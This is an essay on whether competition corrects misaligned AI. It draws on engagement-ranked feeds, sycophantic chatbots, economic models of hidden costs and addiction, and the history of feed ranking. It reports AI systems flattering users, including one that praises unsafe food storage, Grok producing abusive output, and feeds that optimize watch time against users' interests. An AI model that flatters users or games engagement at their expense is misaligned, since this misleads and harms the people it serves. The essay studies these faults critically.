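# Engagement-ranked feeds and flattering chatbots: when markets correct misaligned AI and when they keep the fault

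## The claim that markets correct misaligned AI

Recommender systems and chatbots are two of the most widely used kinds of artificial intelligence, and each has a fault that people have known about for years. Recommender systems choose and order the items each user sees, such as the videos in a TikTok feed. Many put first whatever the user will probably click or keep watching, even if the user won't be glad to have seen it. Chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer questions in ordinary language. They tend to agree with users and praise them, even when the users are wrong. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made this tendency so strong that OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

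Some writers expect firms to fix faults like these, just as a manufacturer fixes a leaking dishwasher, because firms lose money when customers complain or go elsewhere. If they are right, much of the worry about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal applies only to early versions of a product. Feeds and flattering chatbots are a useful test of this claim because customers have had years to react to both.

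### The terms, in one example

Suppose a company runs a cooking app with a feed of recipe videos and a chat assistant. The company wants people to cook better dinners, but it sees only *engagement*, the recorded use of a product, such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time, messages and return visits. So its engineers tune the feed to increase minutes watched. Minutes watched is the feed's *objective*, the quantity that engineers train or tune a system to increase. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that they optimize in place of what they want.

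Minutes watched are a useful proxy up to a point, since people do watch recipes they mean to cook. But they also watch a man deep-fry a watermelon, and a feed optimized for minutes watched will fill up with videos like that. *Misalignment* is the gap between what a system pursues (here, minutes watched) and what its users or the public would want it to pursue.

The assistant's fault comes from the thumbs-up ratings the company uses to train it. When a user mentions leaving cooked rice on the counter for two days, the assistant calls this a clever time-saver, and the user clicks thumbs up. The reply is an example of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users when accuracy or their interests call for something else. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

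Before releasing a new version to everyone, the company runs an *A/B test*, giving random groups of users different versions and comparing what they do. If the group with more watermelons watches for longer, the company keeps the watermelons. According to a May 2025 essay on jasmi.news, real product companies work in much the same way. They try an algorithm, test it, and ship it if the right numbers rise without obvious side effects. The essay also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who once called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs."

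### The optimistic case

In its strongest form, the argument is that firms can correct misaligned AI without working out what human values are, as long as they know which versions lose customers and keep revising. A feed that wastes people's evenings is a bad product, and so is an assistant that gives bad advice. People notice, complain and uninstall. Each departure costs the firm revenue and gives a rival something to advertise. The firm has detailed logs and can ship a repair in days, where a carmaker would need a recall.

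Even critics accept part of this claim. In their August 2026 essay *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders credit the large developers with real progress on the faults they chose to work on, saying that AI systems now use the web and email more easily and stay within their guardrails better.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the engineering version of the argument in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Twin-engine airliners can carry people halfway around the world. LeCun credited decades of refinement for this, rather than the discovery of a general principle of engine safety, and said engine makers have no separate safety group because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet." He expects AI to develop the same way, with engineers adding guardrails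 and correcting the ones that turn out wrong. The interview also describes a commercial motive. Big companies want to preserve their business, so they cannot risk offending too many people, and they fear lawsuits and congressional investigations.

LeCun's optimism, though, was about a different design from today's chatbots, in which a system finds its answers by optimizing an objective with built-in guardrails. In the same interview, LeCun agreed that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, "are not controllable." LeCun has since left Meta, and French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports that LeCun believes language models are intrinsically unsafe.

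The comparison also assumes that AI firms, like engine makers, sell more when their product serves its users better, and this needs checking. Airlines want engines that do not fail, so an engine maker's sales rise with reliability. A feed that holds people for longer scores better on the firm's measure whether or not it is better for them. Nor did commercial motives alone make engines reliable. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of another LeCun talk, bases the comparison with airplane safety on both careful engineering and regulation.

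### What "AI as Normal Technology" says about markets

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most careful statement of a broadly optimistic view. They argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, is a powerful tool that people can keep under control, and that its effects will arrive over decades. They claim less about markets than a reader might expect.

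They define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user because it follows a faulty design or faulty instructions, without anyone meaning harm. They set other definitions aside. Under this definition, a feed that maximizes minutes of use because its developer asked for that is doing what the developer intended, so it counts as misaligned only if it acts against the user's intent. The broader definition given above, which includes the public and leaves out the developer, covers such a feed more easily.

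Their main sentence about market forces concerns accidents, not misalignment. They say that developers and the firms that deploy AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and that in many cases the market will give both an adequate incentive, while "safety regulation should fill any gaps." Elsewhere they predict that market forces will be the main reason firms keep humans in control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, but they add that regulation can and should help.

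"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument about misalignment on how organizations adopt technology. It gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that takes commands too literally would therefore fail in small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. This is plausible for a robot that steals, because its owner hears about the theft, but it is less obviously true of a system whose errors please the person judging it.

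Their evidence that safety pays comes from self-driving cars. They compare four companies:

- Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, deployed its cars conservatively and leads on safety outcomes.
- Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse outcomes, and was about to shut down when they wrote.
- Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it.
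- Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, with the commercial cost still unclear.

"Market success has been strongly correlated with safety," they write, and they think that safety caused the success. But they look at only four companies, one of which had no clear result. Regulation also plays a larger part in their causal story than their summary suggests. They call its role "small but helpful," yet by their own account, losing its license was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. A regulator took Cruise's cars off the road, which is different from passengers choosing another car. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* draws a harsher lesson from the same industry, that without enough regulation and clear standards, companies will cut corners to reach the market sooner.

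Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets fail. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists industries that once raced to the bottom on safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. The last example complicates the jet engine comparison. Companies in these industries could push the costs of poor safety onto other people, and customers found it hard to judge how safe a product was. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the races ended when regulation made the companies bear those costs.

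They concede most of the critics' case about social media. Recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI, they note, and companies have arguably given safety too little weight in designing them. Competition made this worse, because TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations. "Arguably, market forces were insufficient to align revenues with societal benefit," they write, and regulators were slow. They give two reasons why feeds turned out differently from cars. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute what harm feeds do. Transport has also had a century to develop safety standards; in the early decades of the automobile, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's job. Some future uses of AI will resemble transport, they expect, and others social media.

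The best-known optimists about "normal" AI name engagement-ranked feeds as a case where the market fell short. They leave open how to tell in advance whether the market will correct a new product's faults or keep them.

### Objections

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used recommender systems as an example of a misaligned objective in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks can raise its score either by learning what a person likes or by shifting the person's tastes until their clicks are easier to predict. The argument is based on what the objective rewards, not on measurements of what feeds have done. If it is even partly right, it undermines a basic assumption of the market argument, that customers' satisfaction is an independent check on the product.

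The jasmi.news essay blames customers as well as companies. It argues that what people say they want from AI differs from the answers they reward with a thumbs up, and suggests that most people choose a chatbot that indulges them. On this account, sycophancy was never a technical puzzle, because OpenAI was able to make ChatGPT less obsequious and did so once the matter became embarrassing. Schneier and Sanders reach a similar view. They praise developers for fixing other faults, but observe that major models still act far more sycophantic than humans and still answer confidently without evidence. They attribute both faults to a choice to train models that please. Their essay does not document this motive, but technical difficulty alone does not easily explain why developers fixed the other faults and not these.

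In the best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and then to advance too fast for any slow process of correction to keep up. The paper does not address the passages on market forces, but it disputes the idea that a badly behaved system would fail its early tests, citing Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of abuse. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and people went on asking it factual questions.

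The episode supports both sides. Early testing did not stop the release, and the AI Futures Project is right that the least careful firm can set the pace. But the fault was obvious, anyone could take a screenshot of it, and the company acted quickly, roughly as a believer in market correction would predict. The reply gives no figures to show whether many users left.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, writing in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the reply mostly talked past them. They also admitted in the guide that some harmful effects of sycophancy had taken "most observers by surprise." People had foreseen, by analogy with social media, that chatbots might affect mental health, but not what form the harm would take. Their remedy is institutions that can react quickly to unforeseen harms. But in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute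 essay about the misuse of AI, they conceded that the United States government is not good at the ordinary policymaking this requires, which is a problem for anyone who counts on regulation to correct what markets don't.

### Four conditions

The disagreement becomes easier to test if the claim is put as a conditional. Customers' complaints and departures should remove a fault when:

1. the user can notice the fault and trace it to the product;
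2. the person harmed is one whose leaving costs the firm money;
3. a better alternative is available;
4. the fix costs less than the custom it saves.

This list of conditions is a guide, not an established law. Economic models from 1970 onward describe markets in which one of these conditions fails. The histories of feeds and chatbots will show how well the list separates the faults that firms repaired from those they kept.

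Narayanan and Kapoor stress the first condition when they contrast crashes with feeds. Flattery may meet it even less often than feeds do, since someone who receives bad advice in a warm tone can leave satisfied and never connect a later failure with the conversation.

The second explains why the self-driving case needed a regulator. IEEE Spectrum mentions a Cruise car that rear-ended a bus. The people on the bus were not Cruise's customers, so they could not take their business elsewhere. Viewers of a free feed pay nothing, but the firm sells their attention to advertisers, so it loses money when they leave. People harmed by what others watch can't cause that loss, because they have no account to close.

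The third condition requires a competitor that doesn't share the fault. If every cooking app tunes its feed for minutes watched, a user who switches will see the same watermelon videos.

The fourth depends on the full cost of the repair, which includes any lost revenue as well as the engineers' time. Suppose the watermelon videos drive away 1,000 users of the cooking app a year, each worth $20, and a repair costs $5,000. The repair saves $20,000 in revenue and leaves the company $15,000 better off. Now suppose the same videos also keep the remaining users watching long enough to bring in $40,000 of advertising. Removing them would leave the company $25,000 worse off, so it will keep the fault even though 1,000 people a year are leaving because of it. A dishwasher maker loses no such revenue by fixing a leak, because the leak brings in no extra sales. For a feed or a flattering assistant,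 the lost revenue may be the largest figure in the calculation, and an A/B test that tracks only engagement will record the repair as a loss.

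## Why competition can keep a harmful product feature: economic theory from 1970 to 2006

The company with the cooking app kept its watermelon videos because they earned more than they cost. Competition does not always remove such a feature, even though a rival might be expected to build a better app and take the customers. Long before ranked feeds existed, economists studying mostly garages, hotels, printers and cigarettes described several kinds of market in which sellers compete hard, earn little or no profit, and still keep a feature that leaves buyers worse off.

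Low profits do not show that buyers are getting a fair deal. Competition may drive profits to zero while bad prices and bad information persist, as Sarver (2024) warns in *Shrouded Attributes*, lecture notes for a Duke University course. A textbook chapter, *Asymmetric Information*, gives the example of an insect repellent too weak to have any effect. Suppose each bottle costs $3 to make and buyers believe that it works. Rival makers will undercut one another until the price is $3 and nobody makes a profit. Competition has lowered the price, but every buyer still loses $3 because the repellent is worthless.

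### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Whether a product's fault survives competition depends partly on when buyers can detect it. People who buy a useless insect repellent get bitten, and most will not buy it again. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers can judge their quality, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives an example of each type. Petrol is an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows. Clothes are search goods, which buyers can inspect before paying. Wine is an experience good, because buyers learn its quality by drinking it.

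Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. If a mechanic replaces brake shoes that had years of wear left, the new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty. A patient who has lost a healthy appendix also feels fine. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, which uses both examples, points out that buyers can also be unhappy with good treatment. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last checkup, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

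Suppose a garage makes $20 on a brake inspection and $100 on a replacement, and half of the cars that come in need new brake shoes. An honest garage makes $70 per car on average. A garage that replaces the shoes on every car makes $120. Both send their customers away with working brakes, so both get good reviews. The dishonest garage can offer free inspections and still make $100 per car. Drivers who compare the prices they can see will choose the free inspection, so competition moves business toward the garage that cheats.

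Drivers can sometimes avoid this result by getting a second opinion, or by paying for an inspection from a mechanic who doesn't do repairs and so gains nothing by recommending one. But second opinions take time and money, and a driver has to suspect something before seeking one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the literature on the conditions under which the market deters fraud by experts and what happens when those conditions fail.

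One product can also belong to several types at once. A person can judge the tone of a chatbot's answer immediately and the quality of its recipe after cooking the dish. It is harder to tell whether its advice about eating old rice was sound.

### Fees that some buyers overlook

Other costs become obvious after the purchase, and sellers can still profit by hiding them beforehand. A *shrouded attribute* is a cost or feature that the seller hides and some buyers overlook. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson use the term for features that a firm could reveal at almost no cost. One of their examples is printer ink, which costs ten times as much as the printer itself over the life of an inkjet. In research they cite, only 3 percent of owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.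 Hewlett-Packard's website put that cost more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer.

If all buyers reasoned carefully, hiding a price would backfire. They would assume that a printer company that didn't disclose its ink price had expensive ink. Companies with cheaper ink would therefore advertise the price, and only those with the most expensive ink would have any reason to hide it. In 1995 the economist Carl Shapiro argued that competition should also protect poorly informed buyers, because a firm could cut its hidden charges, explain to buyers that they would pay less in total, and win their business.

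Gabaix and Laibson built a model in which this strategy fails. Unaware buyers, whom they call myopic, compare only the advertised base price and then pay the hidden fee. Aware buyers expect the fee and can avoid it with some effort, such as by bringing a cell phone to a hotel that overcharges for calls. The fee has a ceiling because a large enough one would drive customers away or attract a regulator. Aware buyers would rather make the effort to avoid the fee than pay the maximum. Firms can advertise their fees for free, but they cannot turn away aware customers without losing the unaware ones too.

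Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Extras cost the hotel nothing to provide, and it can charge up to $30 for them. Sixty percent of guests don't know about this charge. The other 40 percent avoid it, but the inconvenience is as bad for them as losing $10. Each hotel expects to collect an average of $18 per guest from the charge (60 percent of $30). Hotels compete for guests by passing this money on in lower room prices, so the advertised price falls to $82.

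| Guest | Room price | Fee, or trouble of avoiding it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware, at a hotel with a hidden fee | $82 | $30 | $112 |
| Aware, at the same hotel | $82 | $10 | $92 |
| Any guest, at an honest hotel | $100 | $0 | $100 |

The hotels with hidden fees break even. They collect $112 from 60 percent of their guests and $82 from the rest, an average of $100.

Now an honest hotel opens, with free extras. It has no hidden income, so it must charge $100, and it advertises its rivals' fees to every traveler. A guest who used to pay $112 at an old hotel sees the advertisement and learns how to avoid the fee. The guest stays with the old hotel, which now costs $92. The campaign saves this guest $20 but brings the honest hotel no business, so no hotel has a reason to run it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing."

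Their general condition is short. Let α be the share of unaware buyers, *e* the cost of avoiding the fee, and *p̄* the highest fee the firm can charge. Hiding can survive when

α > *e* / *p̄*

In the hotel example, *e*/*p̄* is 10/30, so hiding survives if more than a third of guests are unaware. Multiplying both sides of the condition by *p̄* makes the reason clearer. Unaware guests pay for a discount of α*p̄* on everyone's room, and an aware guest has to go to trouble worth *e* to benefit from it. When 60 percent of guests are unaware, the discount is $18, well above the $10 of trouble. If only 20 percent were unaware, the discount would be $6, less than the trouble, and aware guests would choose the honest hotel.

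This condition does not depend on the number of competing hotels. Adding rivals lowers the advertised price but doesn't lead hotels to disclose the fee. Compared with a market where everyone pays $100, aware guests gain $8 and unaware guests lose $12. Because the guests who understand the fee benefit from it, they have no reason to leave.

The result is weaker in an extension of the model where customers face the same fee repeatedly and unaware ones eventually learn to avoid it. Suppose the fee comes up six times over the life of a bank account, and unaware customers pay it three times before they learn. The condition then requires the share of unaware customers to be two thirds instead of one third, so 60 percent is no longer enough. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence of such learning from a study of banks, which found that customers paid less in fees the longer they had been with the bank.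 But new customers keep arriving, experienced ones forget, and, most importantly in Gabaix and Laibson's view, firms invent new fees.

They also see drawbacks in each remedy they discuss: compulsory disclosure, warning labels, more competition in the market for extras, and caps on markups. "Nobody yet knows how to compel transparency," they write. Their model deals with hidden prices rather than hidden harms, so applying it to a feed requires an analogy between money and attention.

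### Products that create their own demand

Hidden fees work because some buyers don't look ahead. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) modeled buyers who look ahead perfectly but use a habit-forming product. They counted television among the things people get addicted to, along with cocaine, work and religion. An addict in their theory follows a consistent plan that takes into account how using the product today will change how much they want it tomorrow.

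The theory tracks this change through a stock of past consumption, *S*. The stock works somewhat like water in a leaking tub, and changes over time according to

*Ṡ*(*t*) = *c*(*t*) − δ*S*(*t*) − *h*[*D*(*t*)]

Here *Ṡ*(*t*) is the rate at which the stock is changing and *c*(*t*) is current consumption. The effects of past consumption fade at the rate δ. The last term, *h*[*D*(*t*)], accounts for any spending to make them fade faster, such as on a course of treatment. If someone watches videos for an hour a day, spends nothing on treatment, and a fifth of the stock fades each day, the stock will build up to five hours, at which point the daily hour just replaces what fades.

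Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads the person to consume more later. This happens when past use raises the enjoyment of another hour by more than it raises the hour's "full price," which is the market price plus the money value of the future harm. In a harmful addiction, past use also lowers the person's well-being. A rational person takes the full price into account. As evidence that smokers do, Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that the new information in the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent 11 years later.

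If Becker and Murphy are right, competitors have nothing to correct in a harmful habit, because buyers have already weighed the harm and accepted it. A firm that sold them less would serve them worse. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that unhappiness often causes the addiction, and that these people would be even unhappier without the product. On this theory, a government has reason to tax cigarettes only for *externalities*, the harms to people other than the buyer and seller.

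In their 2001 paper *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi kept the stock of past consumption in their model but questioned whether people stick to their plans. They cite research in which eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit. The average smoker tried about once every eight and a half months, and more than half of serious attempts failed within a week. Someone with a consistent plan might also try and fail repeatedly while learning how hard it is to quit, but Gruber and Köszegi doubted that smokers could learn so slowly.

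Their alternative was *present bias*, an extra weight on the present that leads people to do what they earlier wished not to do. Using a formula from Laibson's earlier work, they supposed that a person values a plan at

*U*₀ + β(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + *U*₃ + …)

where *U*₀ is how well the person does now and the later terms are how well they do in each following period. The number β is less than one, so it shrinks everything except the present. (The full formula also discounts each period a little more than the one before, which makes almost no difference over a few days.)

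Suppose an hour of scrolling tonight gives a person 10 units of pleasure and does 14 units of harm tomorrow, through tiredness and lost time. If β is 0.6, tomorrow's harm counts tonight as only 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. That is less than 10, so the person scrolls, even though the hour does more harm than good. Yesterday the same person would have planned to go to bed instead, because both the pleasure and the harm were still in the future and were both multiplied by 0.6, giving 6 and 8.4.

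The person in the example scrolls only if the bias is strong enough to put β below 10/14, or about 0.71. Gruber and Köszegi report that Laibson used an estimate of 0.6, but they chose a milder 0.9 in their own calculations about smoking, which used monthly periods. At 0.9, tomorrow's loss counts as 12.6, and the person puts the phone down. So the theory alone can't establish that people scroll against their own wishes, though experiments from 2018 onward have measured self-control problems on social media.

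Present bias also affects people differently depending on whether they know they have it. Gruber and Köszegi call people who don't know "naive". A naive person might expect to go to bed early tomorrow and be wrong. "Sophisticated" people foresee the problem and may pay to restrict their own later choices. In one smoking study, participants tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette above their daily limit. A person with consistent preferences would gain nothing from this penalty, because it only makes an unwanted option worse. Demand for limits is therefore a sign of present bias, but naive people have the bias without demanding limits.

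Gruber and Köszegi think the market would undermine products that help people control themselves. If one company develops an injection that makes smoking painful, another has a financial incentive to develop a drug that takes the pain away for an evening. Both products would find buyers, and the same people could buy both at different times of day.

Gruber and Köszegi found in records of smoking among new mothers that consumption fell after a US state passed a tax increase but before it took effect, so smokers were looking ahead. Rational addiction predicts this, but so does their own model, and their data were too imprecise to show which is right. The two theories have very different consequences for policy. Gruber and Köszegi valued the years of life lost at about $30 per pack, around 100 times the estimated harm to others. In their model, even a modest present bias would therefore justify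 an additional tax of at least a dollar per pack to protect smokers from their own later choices.

### When reputation disciplines sellers

Many firms could cheat their customers but don't, so an explanation of market failure must also account for honest sellers. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argue that firms stay honest to keep repeat business. To isolate this motive, they assume that no court enforces promises and that managers care only about money. In their model, buyers cannot recognize high quality before they pay, but they discover it afterward and tell everyone else. A firm caught cheating loses all future sales of any product whose quality buyers can't judge in advance.

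Even perfect word of mouth is not enough to keep producers honest. For example, if good honey costs $10 a jar to produce and competition pushes the price down to $10, an honest producer makes no profit and so loses nothing when customers leave. A producer who sells bad honey that costs $7 a jar to make earns a one-time profit of $3 a jar. Every producer would therefore cheat, buyers would expect it, and only bad honey would sell.

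To keep producers honest, the price has to include a premium that they would lose by cheating. Suppose the interest rate between one purchase and the next is 5 percent and sales stay the same either way. At a price of $10.15, an honest producer earns 15 cents per jar in every period, which is worth $3 today. A cheat earns $3.15 per jar once, at the end of the first period, which is also worth $3 today. Any price above $10.15 makes honesty more profitable. Klein and Leffler describe the premium as "protection money" that consumers pay to get what they were promised. The premium attracts new firms, which compete it away by investing in things like shop signs, brand names and advertising that become worthless if the firm loses its reputation.

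A small premium is enough in this example because customers buy often. If they bought honey once every ten years, the premium would have to be about $1.89 at 5 percent annual interest. It also has to be larger if buyers share information poorly or forget it, or if new buyers who have heard nothing keep arriving. No premium works if everyone knows when the firm will close, because in its last period it has no future sales to lose.

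Warranties help with some of these problems, but only when the promise can be put into words and a court can tell whether the seller kept it. That is feasible for a motor that stops running but much harder for the taste of a hamburger, Klein and Leffler's example of a quality that is difficult to measure. In a later survey of research on contract enforcement, MacLeod concludes that how efficiently repeat purchase works is very sensitive to the characteristics of the good.

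Reputation therefore works well for experience goods that people buy often from a maker they can identify. It fails for credence goods, because buyers who never detect poor quality have nothing to report. Hotel guests do discover hidden fees at checkout, and a hotel might gain in the long run from a name for fair dealing. Gabaix and Laibson cite work by Ayres and Nalebuff which suggests that some firms charge high fees out of shortsightedness. But in Gabaix and Laibson's model, a guest who has learned about the fee gets a better deal by coming back and avoiding it than by going elsewhere, so learning about the fee isn't enough to drive the guest away. Repeat purchases of a habit-forming product are not good evidence of quality, because each purchase makes the next more likely.

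### What the models predict when advertisers pay

Most of these models describe products that have a price, so applying them to a free feed or chatbot takes some translation.

The theory of credence goods suggests that competition will improve whatever users can judge. Free apps should become fast, attractive and entertaining, since anyone can quickly compare them on those qualities. Users can't easily compare how much an app has affected their sleep or whether its advice was correct, so a rival that does better on those points has trouble proving it. Reputation should work better for advertisers, who buy repeatedly, can count clicks and sales, and can move their money elsewhere. Protecting its reputation with them gives the company a reason to keep supplying users' attention.

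The hotel example also applies to a feed. Suppose a feed costs $5 per user per month to run. Sixty percent of users don't notice how autoplay and notifications keep them on the feed, and with their extra hours they bring in $7 each in advertising. The other 40 percent switch these features off, spend only the time they intended, and bring in $2 each. The average is $5, so the company breaks even. A rival that leaves out autoplay and notifications earns $2 in advertising from every user, so it has to charge $3 a month. Users who learn what the features do can pay the $3 or stay on the free feed and switch them off, and they stay if switching them off bothers them less than paying. The predicted result is a large free product, used by less attentive people and by some well-informed people who use it quite happily, alongside a small market for paid alternatives.

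A hotel can pass on its hidden income by cutting the room price from $100 to $82, but an app that is already free can't easily cut its price further. If hidden hours bring in more than the service costs to run, the company may spend the surplus on new features or marketing to compete, or keep it. The model also implies that a paid rival will do better when the free feed is hard to resist, because switching off a few features is then not enough for informed users, who would rather pay. Present bias makes that less certain, because someone who pays for the calmer feed can still open the free one later when tempted.

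The theory of rational addiction gives the most favorable reading of a free feed. Users pay no money, so in this theory they mainly weigh an hour's enjoyment against its effect on their later lives. If they keep scrolling, they must think the hour is worth it, so time spent would be a reasonable proxy for benefit. The theory can be tested because it implies that people will cut back when they learn of a harm and won't pay for limits that only make an app less pleasant.

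When users have present bias, the time they spend on a product overstates how much they benefit from it, and an advertising-funded company earns money from the choice they make at night. In the scrolling example, the extra hour would count as an improvement in an A/B test, even though the user was worse off by 4 and had planned the day before to be asleep by then.

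## How feeds came to be ranked by predicted engagement, 2006 to 2026

Recommender systems did not start out measuring hours of use, the measure by which an extra hour of late-night scrolling counts as an improvement. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million star ratings from half a million of its users and offered $1 million for the algorithm that best predicted ratings. A star rating is imperfect, but it records what someone thought of a film. The social media feeds of the next decade learned mostly from what people did as they scrolled.

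Arvind Narayanan explains why platforms rank posts by predicted engagement in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a March 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company may want revenue, contented users and perhaps some public good, but these goals don't help software choose the next post for one person, because nobody can measure how that choice affects revenue or contentment months later. Engagement data arrives immediately, for every post, and in huge amounts. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who wrote in 2016 that they trained their system on completed views instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or surveys because views gave them much more data.

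Early ranking formulas were simple. Facebook's EdgeRank, in use around 2010, multiplied a score for how close the user was to the person posting by a weight for the kind of post, and gave older posts lower scores. Engineers set the weights by hand, giving photos more weight than text. Machine learning soon replaced EdgeRank. Twitter and Instagram both introduced ranked feeds in 2016. Instagram's users had been missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds. Ranking solved that problem, but companies still had to decide what to rank by.

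### From candidates to a feed

Narayanan finds that the big platforms build a feed in much the same way:

1. A fast, rough search cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates.
2. A machine-learning model predicts how likely this user is to like each candidate, comment on it, share it and so on. It bases the predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
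4. It sorts the posts by score and makes some adjustments, such as spacing out posts by the same person.

In symbols, the score of post *i* for user *u* is

score(*u*, *i*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *P*ₖ(*u*, *i*)

where *P*ₖ is the predicted probability of action *k*, *w*ₖ is the weight on that action, and Σₖ means adding up over all the actions. Facebook also adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster. YouTube's main prediction was the number of minutes a user would watch.

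The predictions come from data, but people at the company choose the weights. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, lists the point values Facebook used as weights in 2018. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30.

Suppose the top of someone's feed could go to a cousin's photo of a birthday cake or to a local page's post about higher parking fees. The model predicts these probabilities:

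| Action | Cake | Parking fees | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 30% | 5% | 1 |
| "Love" reaction | 4% | 0% | 5 |
| "Angry" reaction | 0% | 10% | 5 |
| Reshare without text | 0% | 2% | 5 |
| Significant comment | 1% | 2% | 30 |

If every action earned one point, the cake would score 0.35 and the parking post 0.19. With the 2018 points, the cake scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.80, and the parking post scores 0.05 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 1.25. The posts swap places, although the user and the predictions are the same as before. (The example leaves out the adjustment for closeness, which would help the cousin.)

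If the company gives angry reactions no points, the parking post falls to 0.75 and the cake post narrowly returns to the top. But the parking post would score 1.05 and stay first, even without points for anger, if its chance of getting a comment were 3 percent instead of 2.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube recommended the videos that viewers were most likely to click. Uploaders learned to attract clicks with misleading or sexualized thumbnails, and viewers left once they saw the actual video. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a blog post from August 2012, YouTube acknowledged that its system had rewarded these thumbnails. YouTube now recommended videos that would increase a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on the videos they watched next.

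Watch time rose immediately. When YouTube extended the change to its search results, it described the tests as "less clicking, more watching." Watch time kept growing, by 50 percent a year according to the company figure in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*.

YouTube argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and that longer viewing earns more for its partners. This was true for clickbait, because viewers could tell within seconds that a video was clickbait, and fixing the problem increased both use and revenue. It is among the best examples of market correction in the history of feeds.

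But minutes watched don't show whether people value a video or just find it hard to turn off. Narayanan imagines someone on TikTok who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video, enjoying it at the time and regretting it later. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction," which it judged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it was also planning a metric for "quality watch time," alongside one for total time on the site. In 2023, however, Narayanan still listed expected watch time as YouTube's main objective.

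### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favor posts that led people to interact with friends and family. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, contrasted such interaction with "consuming media in isolation" in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook after the change. According to Nieman Lab, the company said that month that its changes had already reduced use by roughly 50 million hours a day.

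Zuckerberg also expected the change to be profitable. He told investors, "When you care about something, you're willing to see ads to experience it" (Fortune, 2018).

Documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show a more urgent commercial reason. Hagey and Horwitz report that likes, comments and reshares had all fallen during 2017, and that the company feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. In an internal training video, an employee made the optimistic case about markets: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

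Facebook called the new objective "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. To help set the weights, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who the interaction was with than about whether it was a comment or a share, KEYT reports, and Facebook used the answers to adjust how much different relationships counted.

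The change worked by the company's measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, however, many users said their feeds had got worse.

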